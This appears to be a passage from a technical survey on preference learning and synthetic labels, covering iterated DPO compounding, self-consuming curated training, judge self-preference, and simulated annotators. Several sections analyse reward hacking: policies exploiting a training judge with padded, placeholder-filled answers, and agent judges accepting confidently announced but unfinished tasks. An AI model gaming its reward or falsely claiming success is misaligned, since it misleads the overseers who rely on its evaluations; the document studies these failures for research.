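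The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 per cent on RM-Bench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. A version trained on the labels without the explanations scored 80.4 per cent. An ordinary model of the same type, trained only on the million labelled comparisons, scored 79.2 per cent. So the extra labels seem to have added only about one percentage point, and the explanations most of the rest. A larger model that had learned from human feedback wrote the explanations, so they brought in information that the reward model lacked.

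*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels in every round. It builds reward models for individual users, who may each have provided only a few dozen comparisons, and adds a large pool of unlabelled single responses. A single response has no other response to be compared with, so the method has to judge its score in isolation. But scores fitted to comparisons, as noted earlier, are not comparable between prompts.

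PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each human-labelled pair towards zero. For example, a pair scored 101 and 100 and another scored 1 and 0 would both move towards 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a calibrator for each user, a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that a response with that score was the one the user chose. A pooled response becomes a positive example if this probability exceeds a threshold, set between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the dataset. It becomes a negative example if the probability is below one minus the threshold, and otherwise the method leaves it out.

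Xu and colleagues refit the calibrator after every pass through the training data, using only the user's own comparisons. They also restart the reward model from random weights in each round, so earlier mistakes can carry over only through the labels.

In tests on human ratings and on human comparisons of summaries, using the unlabelled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the centring penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. These figures are for users whose comparisons were in the main training data. The responses can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether scores are comparable across prompts.

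Another experiment varied which language models had written the pooled responses. Self-training added 3.2 points when these responses came from the same models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 when they came from entirely different models. The calibrator may have been less accurate on unfamiliar text, or such text may have been less relevant to the test, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

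Confidence filters remove the reward model's low-confidence labels but keep its high-confidence errors. If a reward model strongly overrates long answers, a pair with a long answer and a short one passes the filter easily, while a pair of equal length may not. Filtering can then raise the share of examples that teach the bias. PerSPL's calibrator offers some protection because it compares scores with a user's real choices, but it applies a single curve to all responses. If it learns that a score of 2 usually means a good response, it treats every response with that score the same way, including the overrated ones.

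### Updating the policy against a fixed reward

When the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes, the result depends on which model serves as the reference policy. Let π₀ be the starting policy. With unlimited data and soft labels, the first round of training produces

π₁(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r_φ(x,y)/β).

Suppose the developer uses π₁ as the reference in the second round. The same formula applies with π₁ in place of π₀, so

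π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp(r_φ(x,y)/β) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(2r_φ(x,y)/β).

Each further round multiplies the policy by the same factor. As Kim and colleagues point out, after K rounds the policy is

π_K(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(K · r_φ(x,y)/β).

After K rounds, the policy is the same as one round would give with β/K in place of β. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore optimise the labelling reward as strongly as one round at β = 0.1. As K grows, the probability of the highest-scoring response approaches 1.

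In the earlier example with three responses, the labelling reward overrates C, and only B has any true reward. The next table continues that example at β = 1, and each round's policy becomes the reference for the next round.

| Rounds | Probability of C | Labelling reward | True reward | KL from previous policy | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.300 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.292 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
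| 2 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.163 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.92 | 0.069 | 0.06 | 1.29 |

The true reward barely changes in the first round, then falls to about 0.16 and then 0.07. Each round also moves the policy less than the one before. A developer who tracked only the KL divergence from the previous policy might think training was stabilising safely, even though the distance from the starting policy had quadrupled.

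Compounding is harmful here because the labelling reward is wrong. If the labels followed the true reward, the same three rounds would raise that reward to 0.54, 0.76 and 0.90. Kim and colleagues object to compounding even when the labelling reward is right, because the policy moves past the balance between reward and variety that the chosen β was meant to set.

The simplest remedy is to keep π₀ as the reference in every round. The best policy is then π₀ · exp(r_φ/β)/Z, however many rounds there are. New rounds still reduce estimation error, because they supply fresh pairs from a better policy.

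Kim and colleagues also give a remedy for developers who want to keep the previous policy as the reference. It replaces the labelling reward in each round with

r_φ(x,y) − c · log(π_k(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π_k is the current policy. The second term subtracts what the policy has already learned. If c equals β, it cancels the accumulated tilt completely and gives the same result as keeping π₀. If c is smaller, the tilt keeps growing, but towards a limit of exp(r_φ/c) instead of without end.

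They tested this with REBEL, the squared-loss method mentioned earlier, which uses the previous policy as its reference. One reward model scored the responses and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. REBEL's length-corrected win rate on general chat was 40.8 per cent after one round, peaked at 43.8 after three, and fell to 42.9 after five. With the adjusted reward, it rose from 39.0 to 44.1 per cent over five rounds.

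This pattern fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence for the formula. The decline was less than one point, and REBEL's β rose from 0.000001 in the first round to 0.0001 in the second and 0.01 afterwards. Taken literally, the formula would put nearly all of the tilt in the first round. The adjustment was also small. With c = 0.0003 and β = 0.01, it cancels only 3 per cent of the accumulated tilt per round. Real training stops far short of the exact solution in each round, so something else may explain part of the difference.

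### Imitating selected samples

Compounding can occur even when a model learns only to imitate selected samples, without DPO or rejected responses. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. Its main example is image generators, whose users often see four versions of an image and pick one. The picked images can end up in the training data of later models.

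In each round, the current model produces n samples. A curator picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), which extends Bradley-Terry from two options to n. The next model learns to match the distribution of the picks. With n = 2, each round multiplies each response's probability by twice its average chance of beating another sample from the current model. As n grows, the factor approaches exp(r) divided by its average. In that limit, t rounds of imitation give the same result as one round of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t.

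Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((n − 1)/n) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

where the variance is over the current model's samples and r_max is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The reward therefore keeps rising as long as the samples differ in reward. In the end, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. If the starting model gave some probability to responses with the maximum reward, only those responses remain, in their original proportions.

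The theorem applies to the reward the curator follows, so if the curator follows r_φ, it guarantees nothing about r*. In the three-response example with two samples per pick, the true reward rises from 0.300 to 0.342 and 0.350, then falls to 0.314 and 0.247 in the next two rounds. At first, B and C both replace A, the lowest-scoring response. Once A is rare, C mostly replaces B. Someone who checked human judgements after two rounds would see an improvement and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to continue.

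*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyses a related case in which some curators follow users' true reward and others follow a different one. The paper shows that the true reward is guaranteed to rise if the exponentials of the two rewards have a positive covariance across the current model's samples, but not if the covariance is negative. The covariance depends on which responses the model currently produces, so a labelling reward that is a good guide in early rounds can become a bad one later.

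### Mixing in real data

A common safeguard is to include real data, or samples from the starting model, in every round. Suppose the training set contains λ selected samples for each sample from this reference distribution. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) then stays above its starting value. They also show that if λ is less than 1/(n − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

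−log(1 − λ(n − 1)).

When λ = 0.2, a sixth of the training data is synthetic, and with four samples per pick the limit is about 0.92. The condition becomes stricter as n, the number of samples per pick, grows. The guarantee requires less than a quarter of the data to be synthetic when n = 4, and less than 1/64 when n = 64.

They illustrated both results with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds of retraining on selected pictures. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated pictures became increasingly unequal.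 When they included two real pictures in the training data for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward rose before levelling off.

Real data limit the drift but do not correct its direction. If half of the data in each round of the three-response example come from the starting policy, and the curator chooses from many samples, the true reward settles at about 0.21 instead of falling to zero, which is still below its starting value of 0.30. Wei and Zhang also find that adding real data is not enough when the curators' reward and the true reward have a negative covariance. Fresh human judgements of the policy's new responses would address the error more directly than old examples of good responses do.

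### Cases in which repetition changes little

Repeated training on a model's own output does not always amplify its tendencies. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new model on text from the one before. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. A language model rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and a run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating was at least 15 points above that of the first trained model.

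With ordinary supervised training on chat responses, the traits mostly faded or stayed constant. Some grew, but small changes in the setup could reverse this. Superstitious optimism grew in a model that started from 24 examples of the trait but nearly vanished in one that started from 26. More data made traits last longer but did not make them stronger, and in one set of runs a trait held steady for 20 cycles. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat responses, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs.

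These results are compatible with Ferbach and colleagues' theorem because nobody selected the samples. A model that perfectly imitates unselected text reproduces the distribution it learned from. In the theorem's terms, every sample has the same reward, so the variance is zero and the average reward does not rise. The comparison suggests that the danger comes more from repeated selection in the same direction than from synthetic text itself.

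Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments include a consistent preference that does not come from a reward model. The chosen responses come from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newer version. The traits of mystical bliss and superstitious optimism grew in most settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, they grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

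Amplification often damaged the text, which may make it easier to notice. One model trained with supervised learning eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis. The judge's coherence ratings fell less under DPO, but in one representative run the average sentence became very short by the fourth cycle. These results are only partly reassuring for synthetic preference data, because a plausible bias that grows gradually, such as a preference for confident answers, is harder to spot than an extreme trait.

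The unlimited-data theory does not predict the large difference between continuing and restarting. When chosen responses come from the latest model π_k and rejected ones from π₀, DPO multiplies the reference policy by (π_k/π₀)^(1/β), by the earlier formula for independently drawn pairs. At β = 0.1, each cycle should therefore multiply log(π_k/π₀) by 10 if training restarts from π₀, and by 11 if it continues from π_k. Both should amplify the trait enormously. In practice, a cycle of training produces only part of the predicted change. A restarted model has to learn the whole trait again, while a model that continues adds to what it has already learned.

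Roe and colleagues used the model that began each cycle as its reference policy, so restarting from the initial model reset both the weights and the reference. We can't tell from their results which reset prevented amplification. A developer could continue training from the latest weights and still use π₀ as the reference, as Kim and colleagues do in their on-policy DPO runs.

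## Judging a policy with the reward model that labelled its training data

After training a policy on labels from r_φ, a developer can easily score it with r_φ too, but a higher score than before doesn't show that the policy improved. Training on those labels would usually raise the score even if r_φ measured nothing of value.

### What a higher labelling reward shows

Consider the best policies for one prompt at different strengths of optimisation, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(λ · r_φ(x,y)), where λ = 1/β. At λ = 0 this is the reference policy. As λ increases, the log-probability of each response changes at a rate equal to its score minus the average score. The average of any quantity therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with r_φ among the current policy's responses:

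- average labelling reward: rate of change = Var(r_φ)
- average true reward: rate of change = Cov(r_φ, r*)

A variance is never negative, so optimisation raises the labelling reward whenever the responses differ in score. This would happen even if r_φ were a random number attached to each response. The true reward rises only while its covariance with the labelling reward is positive.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the true reward gained per extra point of labelling reward. In the earlier three-response example, this ratio is 0.15 at the reference policy and −0.17 at β = 1. The labelling reward rises almost equally fast at both points, so tracking it would not reveal that further training now lowers the true reward.

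A higher r_φ score shows that the optimiser worked. If the learning rate were too low or the labels were accidentally swapped, the score would probably stay flat or fall. Scoring the policy's responses to new prompts also tests whether its high scores carry over to those prompts, but not whether the scores are accurate.

### Four graders for the same policies

Liu and colleagues' RSO experiments allow a direct comparison between the labelling model's grades and those of people and other models. The table covers policies trained with the DPO loss on three kinds of pairs: human-labelled pairs, model-labelled pairs from the starting model, and model-labelled pairs selected by rejection sampling. For each of the three automatic graders, it shows how often a policy's response beat a fixed reference response. Human raters saw one response from each policy, rated each from 1 to 5 and chose the best.

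| Training pairs | Labelling model | Second reward model | Prompted judge | Humans: chosen as best | Humans: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: human | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 21% | 3.84 |
| Summaries: starting model | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% | 10% | 3.74 |
| Summaries: rejection-sampled | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 48% | 4.02 |
| Dialogue: human | 51.6% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 15% | 3.04 |
| Dialogue: starting model | 85.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% | 22% | 3.21 |
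| Dialogue: rejection-sampled | 86.9% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 31% | 3.37 |

On summaries, the win rate judged by the labelling model rose by about 4 points at each step down the table, but human ratings fell by 0.10 at the first step and rose by 0.28 at the second. The labelling model's score therefore did not show whether a change made the summaries better or worse. Scores from the other two automatic graders also rose at the first step, though by less.

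The three-way vote exaggerates the difference between 10 and 21 per cent. A policy that often comes second gets few votes, and the rejection-sampled policy may have beaten the other model-labelled policy on the prompts where both did well. The ratings don't have this problem, and they also favoured the policy trained on human pairs. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal when they repeated the comparison with a different loss function, with 11 per cent of choices against 21 and ratings of 3.68 against 3.80. However, the rating differences are small, and both comparisons used the same labelling model and crowd workers from the same platform.

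On dialogue, all four graders ranked the policies in the same order, but the labelling model's scores were a poor guide to where the improvement came from. The win rate under that model rose by 33 points at the first step and 2 at the second, while human ratings rose by 0.17 and 0.16. Someone with only the labelling model's scores might have concluded that rejection sampling added little.

The labelling model's win rates also left little room to measure improvement in a larger policy. At 11 billion parameters, the rejection-sampled policy had a 98.3 per cent win rate against the reference summaries under the labelling model, compared with 94.0 per cent for DPO on human pairs. Under the prompted judge, the win rate rose from 85.0 to 86.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings at this size.

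They call the second reward model "gold", but it was only slightly more accurate than the labelling model on held-out human comparisons (76.1 against 73.2 per cent for summaries, and 70.2 against 69.8 per cent for dialogue). Gao and colleagues' gold model differed in that its scores defined the ground truth.

Another result suggests that the two reward models shared a flaw. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with a loss based on SLiC's, which leaves out the reference policy. When trained on human-labelled summary pairs, these policies scored higher than DPO's under both reward models, at 86.9 against 84.4 per cent and 79.8 against 76.1. Their win rate under the prompted judge was 7 points lower than DPO's. Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as reward hacking. Because people labelled these pairs, the shared preference most likely came from the human data used to train both reward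 models. Human raters did not assess these policies' summaries, so the prompted judge may have been wrong instead.

### Judges related to the source of the labels

A developer who avoids grading with the labelling model may still choose a closely related judge. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the model that supplied the training data can be related to the judge. They can be the same model, one can be derived from the other through further training or training on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

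In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. All three large models then judged these students on two chat benchmarks. The 23.6 per cent score reported earlier for GPT-4o and Gemini corresponds to a judge giving its own student a win rate about 1.6 times as high as the other judge does.

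The next table shows how the score changed with the relationship. All of these students learned by imitating text.

| Relationship between data source and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers, then reused the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers, then used new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
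| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most problematic for someone using public data. One model was trained on the judge's answers, another was trained on that model's answers, and the bias remained almost intact. Knowing a dataset's immediate source is therefore not enough to establish that a judge is unrelated to it.

The much lower score of 5.2 per cent reported earlier for DPO makes sense, because the student learns from its own text and the judge influences it only by choosing between responses. That experiment used just two responses per prompt and one round of training. Picking the best of 64 responses, or repeating the process, would select more strongly for the judge's preferences and could produce a larger bias.

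The size of the effect also depended on which judges the researchers compared. It was between 16 and 28 per cent for every pair that included Gemini, but between −0.1 and 1.7 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. A low score doesn't rule out bias, because the measure compares the two judges with each other. If they have the same preferences and both overrate the same student, the score is zero.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another language model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic cues but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although the cues were present in the text, since a small classifier trained to tell the students apart was right 82 per cent of the time.

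### Tracking a second judge during training

A single comparison of two judges at the end of training can't show whether one has always been lenient or the policy has learned to exploit it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore compared two judges throughout training. They trained the policy with reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Each prompt had a list of criteria, called a rubric. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share met. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, too much to score every training response.

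On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy at first improved according to both judges. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues interpret only the growth of the gap, not its size. If one judge always gives scores 20 points higher than the other, their curves are 20 points apart but still rise and fall together, so a fixed bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This is a good reason to measure several checkpoints instead of one.

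Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could change as the policy changes. For instance, it might penalise a new style that readers would like. Their inspection of the answers makes this less likely. Late in training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the length limit. The disagreements were also one-sided, since the training judge often accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but the reverse happened for at most 3.1 per cent of criteria.

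A second judge can be unrelated to the training reward but come from the same model family as the policy. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, some of them unsafe. One training reward was a simple rule that depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The judge was the largest model in the same family. Reinforcement learning raised the training reward of the smallest policy, which had 2 billion parameters, but lowered the judge's rating by almost 1 point on a ten-point scale.

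Any favouritism due to the shared model family should have helped both versions of the policy, so it is unlikely to explain the decline. It would matter more in a comparison between Qwen and a rival. Yao and colleagues also used the same large model in the training reward for a chart-reading task, and report less reward hacking with its checks than with keyword matching. To the extent that this model also decided what counted as hacking, that result has the circularity they avoided in the first task.

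### Choosing checkpoints with the labelling model

Developers usually save several versions of a policy during training and keep the one that scores best. If the labelling model does the scoring, it determines which version is kept, so it affects the result even when a different evaluator grades the final policy.

Part of the problem is ordinary selection on noise. Suppose 10 checkpoints each have a true win rate of 90 per cent under r_φ. If each is measured on 500 prompts, with independent errors, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the highest of the 10 will be about 2 points too high on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this excess.

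Testing on new prompts doesn't correct systematic error in r_φ. If r_φ overrates a habit that the policy acquires gradually, later checkpoints score higher on any set of prompts, so the developer keeps a late one. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, the stronger judge gave the best checkpoint 67.5 per cent and the policy at step 600 about 46 per cent. The training judge's score kept rising, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen a checkpoint near the end and lost most of that difference.

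Their proposed remedy leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any one of them. Leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 7 points on science questions, from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent. But the best scores reached at any time in the runs with and without the remedy differed by only 2.3 points on science questions and 0.3 on medical questions. A developer who could use the stronger judge to decide when to stop would therefore have gained much less from the remedy. Using that judge to choose the checkpoint would make its score for that checkpoint slightly too high as well.

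Liu and colleagues also used the labelling model to select the checkpoints that human raters compared, even for the policies trained directly on human pairs. The raters might have scored an earlier checkpoint of the model-labelled summariser higher. If so, the reversal on summaries came partly from the choice of checkpoint and not only from the labels. Their results don't separate the two effects.

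### How independent is a second judge?

Using a judge from another company removes the obvious connections, but different judges can still make the same mistakes. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models as judges of AI agents that operate a computer. Each judge read a record of what an agent had done and decided whether it had completed its task. To provide the correct answers, three human annotators labelled each of the 1,019 records, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

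The best of the 27 judges was right 89.7 per cent of the time. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete, which accounted for at least 48 per cent of each judge's errors and two thirds of all errors. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7 per cent of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw made little difference to their accuracy. A policy that learned to fool one judge by confidently announcing success would therefore probably fool many of the others.

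Sun and colleagues measured agreement between the top judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found a value of about 0.71. Accurate judges agree whenever they are both right, so this alone is not strong evidence of shared mistakes. Voting is a better test. If three judges were each right 90 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority verdict would be right about 97 per cent of the time. In practice, a vote among the top three was only about 1 point better than the best single judge.

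*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports a similar pattern for text. Language models judged whether a news article supported a summary of it, and matched the human label 70 to 74 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, two such models would agree on about 60 per cent of summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which come from different companies, agreed on 89 per cent. When both models disagreed with the human label, they may sometimes have been right, since the human raters agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. Even so, treating the two models' judgements as independent would clearly overstate the evidence.

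Agreement between judges is less informative than disagreement because judges can share mistakes. If a second judge's score also rises, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to produce something that both judges overrate. In Liu and colleagues' study, all three automatic graders scored summaries as improved, but human raters saw no improvement. If the second judge's score falls while the first's rises, at least one is wrong about the change, and the developer knows to investigate.

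### A claim of no reward hacking

The 2025 study of sampling quality by Kim and colleagues shows how hard it is to rule out overoptimisation without an independent grader. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model and a public preference dataset. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses, scored them along with the original chosen response, and made the highest-scoring one the new chosen response. They then ran DPO and repeated the procedure, sampling from the trained model.

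The policies were compared by sampling eight responses from each to every held-out prompt and taking the highest score. The scores came from r_φ, the same reward model that had picked the chosen responses in the training data. The two-round policy scored higher than the policy trained with DPO on the original pairs on 58.6 per cent of prompts. By the covariance argument, such a rise is expected whether or not r_φ is accurate.

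Kim and colleagues recognised the risk and also ran four standard tests, with these scores in per cent.

| Test | DPO on original pairs | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 64.0 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 58.9 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 80.5 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| IFEval, following explicit instructions | 76.2 | 76.2 | 68.6 |

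The paper describes performance as largely stable and concludes that there was "no sign of reward hacking". The table doesn't support a conclusion that strong. After two rounds, all four scores were lower than for DPO on the original pairs, and IFEval had dropped by 7.6 points. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is a little under 3 points, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

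The table doesn't prove that reward hacking occurred either. The two-round policy had more training than the original one, and extra training of any kind can erode skills that the training data don't exercise. Kim and colleagues trained a control for two rounds on the original pairs, and the policy with improved responses beat it on 54.1 per cent of prompts. But that comparison used the same reward model, and they give no benchmark scores for the control. Longer training would be the likely cause if the control's IFEval score also fell to about 69, while the selected responses would be suspect if it stayed near 76.

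The four tests also measure something different from the reward. A policy could keep its mathematics score while its chat answers became padded or flattering, a change that a reward model for general chat might encourage. Human ratings of the same held-out responses would check the reward scores more directly, as would grades from an unrelated judge, though the reservations above apply to that judge.

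### The same kind of model in two roles

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object. Both estimate how good a piece of generated text is, and both are meant to match human judgments. The two research communities nevertheless work largely separately. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations between the fields made up less than 10 per cent of the total.

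Some evaluation metrics have also been used as rewards. Before reward models fitted to human preferences became common, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems against metrics that counted words shared with a reference text. The systems learned to produce high-scoring text that was not fluent. Later metrics compared meaning, and researchers used some of those as rewards too. Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o. It did worse on translations into English, scoring 59 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 71 per cent from German and 77 per cent from Chinese.

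If reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object, nothing in a model's design makes it safe to use as a grader. The reliability of its scores depends on how the policy was trained. A metric's published agreement with people is usually measured on responses that weren't optimised against it, so that agreement may not hold for a policy trained on the metric's labels. Gehrmann makes a similar point with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and recommends that the two fields share methods but not use the same model for both training and evaluation.

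An average of several metrics can hide declines in some of them if another was the training target. The image-generation study *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* trained a model on pairs labelled for how accurately an image reproduced requested text. With one version of DPO, text accuracy rose by 58 per cent compared with the starting model, while three metrics not used in training fell by 22, 17 and 2 per cent. The average change across all four metrics was a 4 per cent gain, which becomes a 14 per cent loss when text accuracy is excluded. Part of that loss may be due to the trained model using weaker prompt guidance than the starting model in this comparison. At the starting model's guidance setting, text accuracy rose by 19 per cent and the other three metrics still fell, by 27, 21 and 5 per cent.

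## Simulated annotators in experiments on preference learning

If an experiment defines the labelling reward as the truth, it is correct to grade with that reward. The experiment's weak point is the formula that turns the reward into labels, because the learner usually assumes the same formula.

### The inverse crime

Researchers in physics and engineering call this an "inverse crime". Solving an inverse problem means working backwards from a measurement to its cause, for example from a reflected wave to the position of the mirror that reflected it. To test a method, researchers often choose a position, calculate the wave a mirror there would reflect, and check whether the method returns that position. Colton and Kress coined the term in a 1992 textbook for using the same model to generate the data and to invert them. They warned that this makes the inversion trivial, and advised that the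 program generating the data should have "no connection" to the one inverting them.

Wirgin (2004) argues in *The inverse crime* that using the same model to generate data and to interpret them is not always a fault. The paper uses simple cases with one unknown, p, and one measurement. If the measurement is p − p² and the true value of p is 0.3, the measured value is 0.21. A method that uses the exact formula finds two answers, 0.3 and 0.7, and the data don't favour either. In another case, the unknown is the position of a mirror. At a single frequency, positions half a wavelength apart reflect the same signal, so infinitely many positions fit. Measurements at other frequencies can help, because only the true position stays the same at every frequency. Using the same model revealed the ambiguity in both cases, and for the mirror it also suggested a remedy.

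Wirgin also considers the case where the model that produces the measurement differs from the one the method assumes. If the measurement is p + 0.5p² but the method assumes it is p, a true value of 0.4 comes back as 0.48, an error of 20 per cent. The method returns a single answer with no indication of the error. Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not follow Colton and Kress's advice.

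That only helps someone who has the right model. With real data, as Wirgin acknowledges, nobody knows the exact formula behind the measurements, so it is useful to know that a wrong formula would make the results 20 per cent worse. The two positions are compatible, because a test with matching models gives strong evidence against a method that fails it but little evidence for one that passes.

### Bradley-Terry in both directions

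In preference learning, the inverse crime is to draw labels from the Bradley-Terry formula and then fit them with a reward model or DPO, both of which assume that formula. The earlier example with three responses did this. The formula rules out preference cycles and makes surprising labels most common when two responses are nearly equal, but human labels need not follow either pattern.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested both matching and differing models. Their annotators compare short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid, where each move earns or costs reward. They studied two preference models:

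- The summed-reward model adds up the reward in each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals.
- The regret model applies the same formula to how far the moves fell short of the best ones available.

Suppose every move costs one point until the van reaches its destination. Two clips of two moves each have the same total, −2, even if the van drives towards the destination in one and away from it in the other. The summed-reward model therefore rates the clips equally, while the regret model rates the first one higher.

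Knox and colleagues first had each model label its own training data on 100 randomly generated grids. For each grid, they fitted a reward to the labels, computed the best policy for that reward, and scored the policy with the true reward. The table shows the number of grids on which the policy was close to optimal.

| Labelled pairs | Summed-reward model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
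| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

Even with 3,000 pairs and the correct formula, the summed-reward learner failed on 9 grids. Knox and colleagues also prove that in some tasks it can fail with unlimited labels. Adding two points to the reward for every move doesn't change any comparison between clips of the same length, but it turns a one-point penalty per move into a one-point gain, so the best policy is never to arrive. The experiment in the table partly avoided this problem by including clips in which the drive ends early, with the reward after the end fixed at zero. Without those clips, the summed-reward learner did worse, but the regret learner did not.

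The same ambiguity also affected learning from human labels. Knox and colleagues taught people the reward as dollar amounts and collected their preferences. From the first 1,437 labels, the summed-reward learner produced a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The regret learner scored 0.999. After studying the summed-reward learner on synthetic labels, the team suspected that certain kinds of pairs were missing and collected human labels for them. With all 1,812 labels, both learners were close to optimal. Removing only the pairs with early endings brought the summed-reward learner's score back to −12.7. The inverse crime was useful here in the way Wirgin describes, because it helped explain a failure on real data.

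Knox and colleagues then fitted each learner to labels from the other model. Each learner did best on labels from its own model, and the summed-reward learner performed better on regret labels than the regret learner did on summed-reward labels. The better learner therefore depended on which model supplied the labels, so a researcher who used only one label generator could have determined the winner by choosing the generator.

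The choice between these two models matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues note that the models coincide when both clips start from the same state, each move has only one possible outcome, and both clips run to the end of the task. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions if each token counts as a move, but unfinished responses or excerpts from an agent's work may not.

### Scripted teachers

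*B-Pref*, a benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), tests learners on several departures from the standard formula. It has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, all simulated. Its six "scripted teachers" are programs that use the task's true reward to compare clips of the robot.

| Teacher | How it labels a pair of clips |
|---|---|
| Perfect | The clip with the higher total reward always wins |
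| Random | Draws the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability |
| Mistaken | Like the perfect teacher, but flips 10% of labels |
| Skipping | Like the perfect teacher, but discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold |
| Indifferent | Like the perfect teacher, but declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Like the perfect teacher, but gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the end of the clip counts most |

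The learners always fit a Bradley-Terry model to summed rewards, so only the random teacher matches their assumptions exactly. Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms, which did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers but often poorly with the random and mistaken ones, whose labels can be wrong. Noisy labels can therefore make a test hard even when the learner's model matches the teacher's. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs even worked better than a perfect label for every pair.

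The mistaken teacher also produces labels that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit, because it flips every comparison with the same 10 per cent probability. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A beats B 90 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often. Each of those rates corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 points, so the gap between A and C should be about 4.4 points, and A should beat C about 99 per cent of the time. With this teacher, A beats C only 90 per cent of the time.

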